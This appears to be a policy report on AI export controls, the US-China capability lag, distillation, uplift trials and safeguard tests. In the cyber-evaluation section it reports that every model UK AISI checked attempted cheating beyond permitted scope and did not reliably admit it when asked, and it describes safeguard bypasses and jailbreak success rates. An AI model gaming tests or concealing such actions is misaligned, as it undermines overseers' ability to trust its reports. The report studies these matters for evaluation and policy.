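The answer also justifies keeping the model from attackers, but it does not explain why the US government needed to exclude an allied cyber agency. Vetted access would protect allies in both ways, but it would create more places from which the model could leak. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), recommends a standard procedure for sharing capabilities with allies in advance, and blames the American reversals for "self-induced whiplash". FDD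 also wants tighter chip controls on China, so it objects to how Washington restricted the models, not to restriction itself.

### China discusses limits on its own models

On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The officials considered limits on both open-weight and closed models, including some the companies had not yet released. They also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security crime and limiting who could invest in Chinese AI companies. They had decided nothing, and any limits might apply only to future models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* summarises the report.

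A possible design already existed. In May the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University had proposed three tiers at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe them:

| Technology | Chen's proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file a notice with the regulator |
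| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment |
| Core to national security | No open release, or only within strict limits |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that nobody could publish, such as those whose weights would help make the components of a biological or chemical weapon. This would be narrower than the American restriction because it would depend on a particular danger and not on the user's nationality.

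The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It soon overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for web design code, according to The Wire China. On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Moonshot published the full weights ten days later.

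Webster warns against reading the speech as a decision in favour of open weights. Xi has paired development with security since 2014, and Chinese regulations give the two equal emphasis. Officials can cite the speech to justify either permitting a model or stopping it.

### Why Beijing let strong models out

The Chinese government could have stopped these releases, so officials presumably found the risk acceptable. Webster offers several explanations, based partly on conversations with Chinese experts. China already watches its internet closely, so officials have little reason to fear that dissidents will use an open model to organise. Foreign intelligence services could already break into Chinese systems, and an attacker needs skilled people and computing power as well as a model. Officials may also expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block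 a later release.

Open release also benefits China. Foreigners build products on Chinese technology and may buy Chinese cloud services. Cheung and Wang add that Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model once its weights are public. China's shortage of computing power makes this help valuable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, though he was trying to raise money from them.

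Some Chinese scholars defend open weights on grounds of national security. A ministry or army that holds the weights can run a model offline and train it on secret data, and no supplier can switch it off. American officials have also cited national security to justify keeping models closed. The two sides differ partly because the one with the stronger closed models has more to lose from publishing them.

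Companies also make their own decisions about whether to publish model weights. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series closed, probably for business reasons, then resumed publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. Anyone who saw only the first decision could have mistaken it for a government crackdown.

### What China had decided by December

The draft controls of 16 October turned part of the July discussion into a formal proposal. They would add 14 technologies to China's list of prohibited exports and 26 to its restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of these 40, 23 concern AI. AsiaOne reports that companies exporting open-source technology, or running their own computing centres abroad, would get simplified licences.

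One requirement, that exporters register certain technology transfers, took effect immediately on 16 October. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 weights also became public that month.

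Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. No final version was public by early December, so registration was the only new requirement known to be in force. China had set up the means to restrict its models but was still allowing strong ones to be released.

### Hedging by other countries

A country that fears losing American models can download the weights of a Chinese one, which will keep working whatever officials in Washington or Beijing decide later. Cheung and Wang cite Singapore's national AI programme, which built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, as part of a wide uptake of Chinese models. The programme did so before June, so the shutdown cannot have been the cause, though it may have made the choice look wiser.

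Governments often keep ties with both the United States and China. Singapore signed the American-led declaration in November while using a Chinese model at home. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries get AI. China had been preparing it since 2025.

The hedge has limits because a downloaded model does not improve by itself, and the July discussions showed that Beijing might stop publishing its best weights. A country would then have a working but ageing model. The country might also adopt Chinese standards along with the model. The scholar Zhang Huibin has openly recommended "using technology to carry rules", because users of a model tend to accept the norms that come with it.

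American companies hedge too. FDD mentions reports that Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek from American data centres as a cheaper alternative to its other models. Price is an obvious motive, so it is hard to tell how many users left American models because they feared a cut-off.

### Did China copy the United States?

Several facts suggest that the June order influenced Beijing:

- The ministry held its meetings in the weeks around the order and its withdrawal.
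- Officials discussed limiting foreigners' access to closed models, as Washington had just done.
- They gave national security as a reason and turned to export law, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had.

Others suggest that China had reasons of its own:

- Chen presented the three tiers in May, before the order, and other Chinese scholars had argued for tiered rules since 2024.
- Mythos had worried Chinese officials because of what it could do to Chinese networks, whoever was allowed to use it.
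- China was already protecting its technology. It was investigating whether the start-up Manus had broken export law through its ties to the American company Meta, and it had used the same export list in 2020 to control recommendation algorithms like TikTok's.
- The October draft also covers gene therapies and solar power, which have no connection with Fable 5.

China's draft exempts hosted access, the one thing the American order restricted. This is the strongest evidence that China was not imitating the order, since a government that wanted to copy it or retaliate against it would hardly have exempted hosted access.

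Timing cannot settle the question, because both governments may have reacted to the same event. Anthropic described the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview in April. American officials began planning tests soon afterwards, and Chinese security firms called for a "Mythos-class" model of their own. Some of the ministry's meetings may have taken place before 12 June. The United States and China also set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, so the order did not end their cooperation.

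There is a better case that China reacted to an older American restriction, the controls on chips. Webster notes that a chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users while training their next models. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for the shortage, because developers around the world then help improve the models. Companies also have other motives. A director at Z.ai said that openness brought fame and that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service. But if the chip controls did encourage open release, they helped put strong models where no government can recall them, even as they slowed a rival's training.

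## Measurement: how long restrictions keep a capability scarce

The chip controls are the only American AI restriction with several years of data. Officials use them to limit Chinese developers' computing power and so keep Chinese models behind American ones. If the controls work, China should have fewer chips than it otherwise would, and its models should take longer to match American ones. Chinese models should gain ground abroad if the controls drive users to other suppliers.

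### Chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made slower versions for China that stayed within the limits. The bureau tightened the limits a year later to cover those versions, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need.

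The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, but by August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 the president said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200 if the government received 25%. Mills (2026) writes in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

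The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again. It covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement for those five countries. A comparison of China before and after October 2022 therefore averages over several policies, some of which had opposite effects.

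### How much computing power China has

Public estimates are rough. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that, among the large AI computing clusters it could identify, the United States had 75% of the performance and China had 15%, which would give China a fifth of America's capacity. The count covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. DeepSeek's founder gave investors a much lower figure, 5%. Counts by location also omit the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a gap the November rule is meant to close.

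Estimates of Chinese chip production are no firmer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Mills puts Chinese makers' share of China's AI server market at 41% in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55%, down from roughly 95% in 2022. Chinese output must have grown a great deal, because if Chinese makers' sales had stayed flat, the whole market would have had to shrink by almost 90% for their share to rise that much. But market share does not measure how fast the servers are.

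EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the scale of chip smuggling is still unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the median is about right, smugglers supplied China with about 70% as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were probably faster.

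Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips to China (Caro 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*). Yang found some evidence of this smuggling in procurement records (2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*).

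*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that American prosecutors have brought four federal cases since 2025 over hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 10,000 chips, which is the bottom of the think tank's range. Court cases establish only a minimum, and the true total could be many times larger.

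### What the controls cost companies

Economists have measured the effect on American suppliers more carefully than the effect on China. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024), in a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not target. Their share prices fell by more than those of comparable companies, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value, and they later had lower profits, less bank lending and fewer employees. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

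The $130 billion is what investors expected the controls to cost, so the companies may have lost more or less than that in sales. The study also covers export controls in general, many of them older than the chip rules.

The effect on targeted firms is harder to isolate. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29% in 2021, after the US government cut it off from advanced chips, but by 2024 it was close to its 2020 level. Some of the fall came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business, though Huawei sold Honor because of the controls. In those years Huawei also became China's main maker of AI chips. A restriction can therefore hurt a company badly and still leave it a stronger competitor in the field the restriction was supposed to protect.

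### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers convert test scores into a capability lag, which is a length of time, by looking for the date when the leading model was about as good as the laggard is now.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.60 on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.45. A higher-scoring American model had thus been available for 153 days, or about five months, when Kimi K2.6 was released.

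Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers for the same model.

| Way of counting | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|
| Time since the release of GPT-5 (150.00), a former leader that it outscores | 8.4 months |
| Its distance from the best model of the day (6.13 points), at 14 points a year | 5.3 months |
| Time since the release of Gemini 3 Pro, which outscores it | 5.0 months |
| Time since the release of GPT-5.2 (153.72), if it counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro | 4.3 months |

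The second row uses the rate of frontier progress Epoch AI found for the period since September 2024. The last row allows for error in the scores. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.44 to 159.28, so the model may be as good as Gemini 3 Pro. The estimates also change as new test results come in. GPT-5.2's score rose by 1.69 points between two versions of the index, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at the frontier.

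Published estimates may differ by two or three months only because they use different methods. This is a problem for policy, because many restrictions could delay a capability's spread by about that long at best.

### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI repeated this kind of calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of statistical re-runs of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the lag to six months. The lag had averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so on this measure it grew slightly.

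In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data run to about the end of 2025.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. It borrowed a method from school examinations, in which the chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability *θ* and the task's difficulty *δ*:

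*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

Fitting this formula to many models and tasks gives each model one ability score. On the centre's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus 28. Every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at the difficulty where DeepSeek's model solves half.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months, shorter than CAISI's estimate, because the two used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI developed, DeepSeek's model scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer could have trained for. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department,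 so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese products.

For restrictions that aim to stop cyber attacks, the most important estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its researchers tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but was nearly seven months behind on the long attack. The researchers trust the second result less because it rests on fewer tests. Open-weight models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

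| Source | What it compares | Date of data | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber ability | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

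Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. Such small percentages are a poor guide to the lag in time, because on a test that both models have almost mastered, a lag of many months may lower the score by only a few percentage points.

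Every estimate in the table compares models that outsiders can test. If an American company withholds a stronger model, the true lead is longer than the measured one. Restricting release can even shrink the measured lead, because it holds down the American score while Chinese developers keep improving their models.

### Kimi K3 and the abilities that Anthropic withheld

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 changed many people's view of the AI race between the United States and China. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

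The model was certainly strong. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) rated it as comparable to GPT-5.5, which had come out only 12 weeks earlier, and ranked it second to Anthropic's Fable 5 on a private test of office work. On the tests that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35, as scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Other results were much further from parity. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. China's developers had kept up their pace, and the release attracted attention partly because Kimi K3 did best on the kind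 of work that people notice.

The gap was widest in the cyber abilities that had worried officials. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. They also asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

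Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems.

These tests give a rough idea of how long Anthropic kept Mythos Preview's abilities scarce by holding the model back. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April. UK AISI counted both models among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. By the summer, four closed models on public sale had completed the 32-step attack, and the best of them did so in seven attempts out of ten.

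Anthropic's lead over its closest American competitor thus lasted a few weeks at most. Its lead over open-weight models lasted longer, since the best of them still could not take full control of the Chrome software in July. The longer lead matters more for keeping the capability from criminals, because OpenAI can refuse requests and close accounts, but Moonshot cannot take back weights it has released.

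### Distillation

Some of China's progress may come from distilling American models. To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights and avoids some of the expensive trial and error that went into building it. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

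Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

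The number of exchanges does not measure how much the resulting models improved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides had an interest in their answer, because attributing the narrower gap to copying makes American companies look better and Chinese engineers look worse.

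The effect of American companies' safeguards against distillation is more informative. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because those safeguards had improved. The claim comes from one anonymous person, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same month. If the claim is right, Z.ai had depended on the outputs of American models to stay on schedule.

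The Decoder raised the possibility that distillation also explains why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyber attacks than at web design. American companies screen out many requests for attack code, so a developer who trains on their models' answers would get few examples of it. If that explanation is right, safeguards on a hosted model stop some users from misusing it and also keep the most dangerous abilities out of models trained on its answers.

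The computing power used to train each model fits this account, but also fits others. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 1/86 of the computing power that the American company xAI had used for Grok 4 half a year earlier, though the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. The two models have almost the same score. Moonshot may have saved computing power by learning from American models, by finding more efficient methods because chips were scarce, or by starting later, when developers knew more about what worked.

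### Who uses Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%.

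The amount of text that models process is a better measure of use than downloads. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people, while an automated system may download the same file every night. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models had handled an average of 13% of its traffic over about a year. Their share had been around 1% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks.

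OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices and switch easily, so its figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use. The figures leave out subscribers to ChatGPT and similar services, as well as everyone who runs a downloaded model on private computers, including hospitals and armies that would do so because they fear losing access to a foreign service.

Both counts show that users had a large and growing alternative before the order of June 2026. Because the counts predate the order, they cannot show whether it drove users away. To measure displacement, a researcher would need to follow the same customers before and after June and ask those who switched why they did, and many would probably mention price.

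### Did the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

On the favourable reading, the controls have delayed Chinese AI companies by enough months to matter. The companies acknowledge that they are short of chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, The Business Times reported, and Z.ai's flagship may not appear until 2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives a similarly bleak account.

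Even a few extra months can let defenders repair many more flaws, as in the earlier example of 1,000 software flaws.

On the unfavourable reading, the controls sped up China's shift away from American chips. Nvidia lost much of its Chinese market to local makers, and Chinese developers learned to get more out of fewer chips and published their weights partly to make up for the shortage. China's lag in cyber ability also shrank between 2025 and July 2026, while the controls were in force. If this continues, Washington will eventually be unable to slow China by withholding chips, because China will no longer need them.

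The two readings can both be true of different periods. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the latest restrictions reduced access to chips in the short term and gave Beijing another incentive to develop its own. A government that needs a year to repair its hospitals' software could reasonably accept that tradeoff, but it would be a bad one for a government that wants to stay ahead for decades.

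The measured lag cannot show whether the controls slowed China, because nobody can observe China without them. Suppose that Chinese models are seven months behind. If they would have been four months behind without the controls, the controls added three months to the lag. If they would have been eight months behind, because Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia and had less reason to economise, the controls shortened it by a month.

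Measuring how the lag changed after each new rule does not solve the problem either. Officials tend to tighten controls when China seems to be catching up, as they did four months after Kimi K3, so strict rules and short lags will often appear together even if the rules work. China also began subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, so not all of the industry's growth since then is a response to the controls.

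The rule of November 2026 offers a somewhat better test, since people at Moonshot made a forecast before they knew the result. But American companies were also blocking distillation at the time, so either measure could explain a late release. Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the two causes. The new rule is the more likely cause if companies that rented most of their chips abroad fall behind those that train on Huawei's. If companies that relied on answers from American models fall behind regardless of which chips they use, the measures against distillation are the more likely cause.

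The answer also affects whether American companies could slow down for safety without losing their lead. The bloggers tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the current lag is the wrong measure for that decision, because part of China's ability comes from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If the leaders paused, their imitators would have less to copy. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. Developers who kept gaining 14 points a year would close that gap in about seven months. If the lack of new American models to learn from halved their pace, they would need almost 14 months.

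## Controlled tests: how much danger access to a model adds

The capability lag indicates how long a model's abilities will stay scarce, but not whether they are dangerous enough to restrict. Governments and companies depend on experiments to judge that. Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. In a capability test, researchers give a task to the model alone, often with its safeguards switched off. In a safeguard test, they ask the model for harmful help and count how often it complies.

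A model that scores high on a capability test may still be safe enough to share, because people may be unable to act on its answers, or its safeguards may stop them from getting any.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In summer 2025 a METR researcher worked with the research group Active Site to test whether beginners could carry out laboratory work with such advice.

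*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their usual misuse filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. The staff who judged their work did not know which group each participant was in.

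Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

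The group with models did better on other measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large average gain unlikely.

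The gains were much larger for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants from outside the sciences alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one task each.

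Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

Laboratory work requires manual skill, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a later analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because researchers exaggerate how much hands-on knowledge matters.

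The laboratory result is also a poor guide to the newest models and to more skilled users. The laboratory participants used models from mid-2025, and neither study gave models to trained biologists. A graduate biologist may fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" (able to use a discovery but not to make it) better than a beginner who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. On the other hand, an attacker would first have to obtain the equipped laboratory and materials that the participants were given.

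Even a large uplift might not increase the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This estimate is a judgement, but it is plausible because few people want to cause an outbreak and those who do face other obstacles.

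### Models attacking simulated networks

Capability tests are more informative about cyber attacks, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

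It was also the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reporting the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI added results for Kimi K3. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of successes.

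| Model | Attacks completed | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | Under 1% to 45% |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the strongest models. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer Mythos Preview stood out more clearly on a second simulated attack, which it completed in three of ten attempts and which no model had completed before.

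The institute also measures how long a task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the trend. But the estimate for the strongest models is very uncertain, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could not measure its limit.

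The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they have no defenders, a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm, and it starts with a way into the network. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Webster adds that Anthropic found serious flaws with Mythos by having a team of security experts use it with a great deal of computing power, and that a criminal with the same model might achieve much less.

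Some scores may also be too high, because a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear to have solved a hard problem. UK AISI looked for cheating in its cyber tests, meaning actions outside the permitted scope, and found that every model it checked had attempted it. Asking the models about the cheating did not reliably reveal it, so testers have to monitor what they do.

### Whether safeguards hold

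In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or carry out offensive operations. Its users therefore have access to all of its hacking ability, which is greater than that of earlier open-weight models. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June.

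The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the assessment does not show how much better those safeguards are. Stronger safeguards also would not have kept Kimi K3's abilities from a determined user for long, because anyone with the weights can alter the model.

Developers often report safeguards as an average refusal rate, but attackers can ask more than once. The American company Reflection AI released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. If every harmful request had an independent 11.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a single answer may be of little use, but the average still makes the safeguards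 look stronger than they would be against a persistent attacker.

Users of closed models also got past safeguards. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses. AISI reported on its blog in February 2026 that an automated technique could defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Developers can fix a hosted model after such a discovery, so each version needs a new safeguard test.

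Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. If so, it would be a useful obstacle for beginners but less of one for people who know how to retrain a model.

### A test for the Fable 5 dispute

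The June order raised a question of marginal risk. The government considered the bypass in the Amazon report dangerous, and Anthropic replied that other public models could produce the same result. Both could have been right, because reproducing one demonstration does not show what else an attacker could have obtained through the bypass.

To settle the matter, independent testers would need a fresh set of flaws that no model had seen in training. They would give the set to the best alternative available to attackers, to Fable 5 through the bypass, and to Fable 5 with no safeguards. Each would have the same amount of computing power. The share of Fable 5's additional ability that the bypass exposed would be

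(bypass score − alternative's score) / (score without safeguards − alternative's score)

Suppose, for illustration, that the alternative exploits 20 of 100 flaws and Fable 5 without safeguards exploits 65.

| Flaws exploited through the bypass | Share of additional ability exposed |
|---|---|
| 22 | 4% |
| 40 | 44% |
| 60 | 89% |

A result near the first row would support Anthropic, and one near the last would support the government. In the middle case, officials could reasonably ask the company to suspend the model until it fixed the fault.

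The alternative model must be tested in the form attackers can use. GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on may be less useful to them than a weaker open-weight model that complies with their requests. The result would also depend on the date of the comparison, since Kimi K3 came out only after the order had ended.

The Chrome tests suggest that a complete bypass of a leading model's safeguards would have given attackers an ability they could not have got from an open-weight model in June. With their safeguards off, the best American models could take full control in about half of the tasks. Anthropic said that nobody had found a complete bypass, so the dispute is about how much of this extra ability the partial bypass made available.

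Officials could have made this comparison quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, but the June restrictions lasted 18 days. If the Commerce Department had comparable results before it acted, it has not published them.

An uplift trial could then test whether people gained as much as one would expect from the models' scores. Reflection AI gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, a suitable comparison because it measured what the new model added to an existing one. The trial found no significant difference, but groups of ten can easily miss a large effect. If two people in one group succeeded at a task, at least eight in the other would have to succeed for the difference to be significant by the usual standard.

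A trial would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 20% to 40%. Detecting an increase from 20% to 30% would take about 290 per group. The government and the company would also have to agree beforehand on the largest difference they would ignore, because failing to detect a difference does not prove that two models are equally dangerous.

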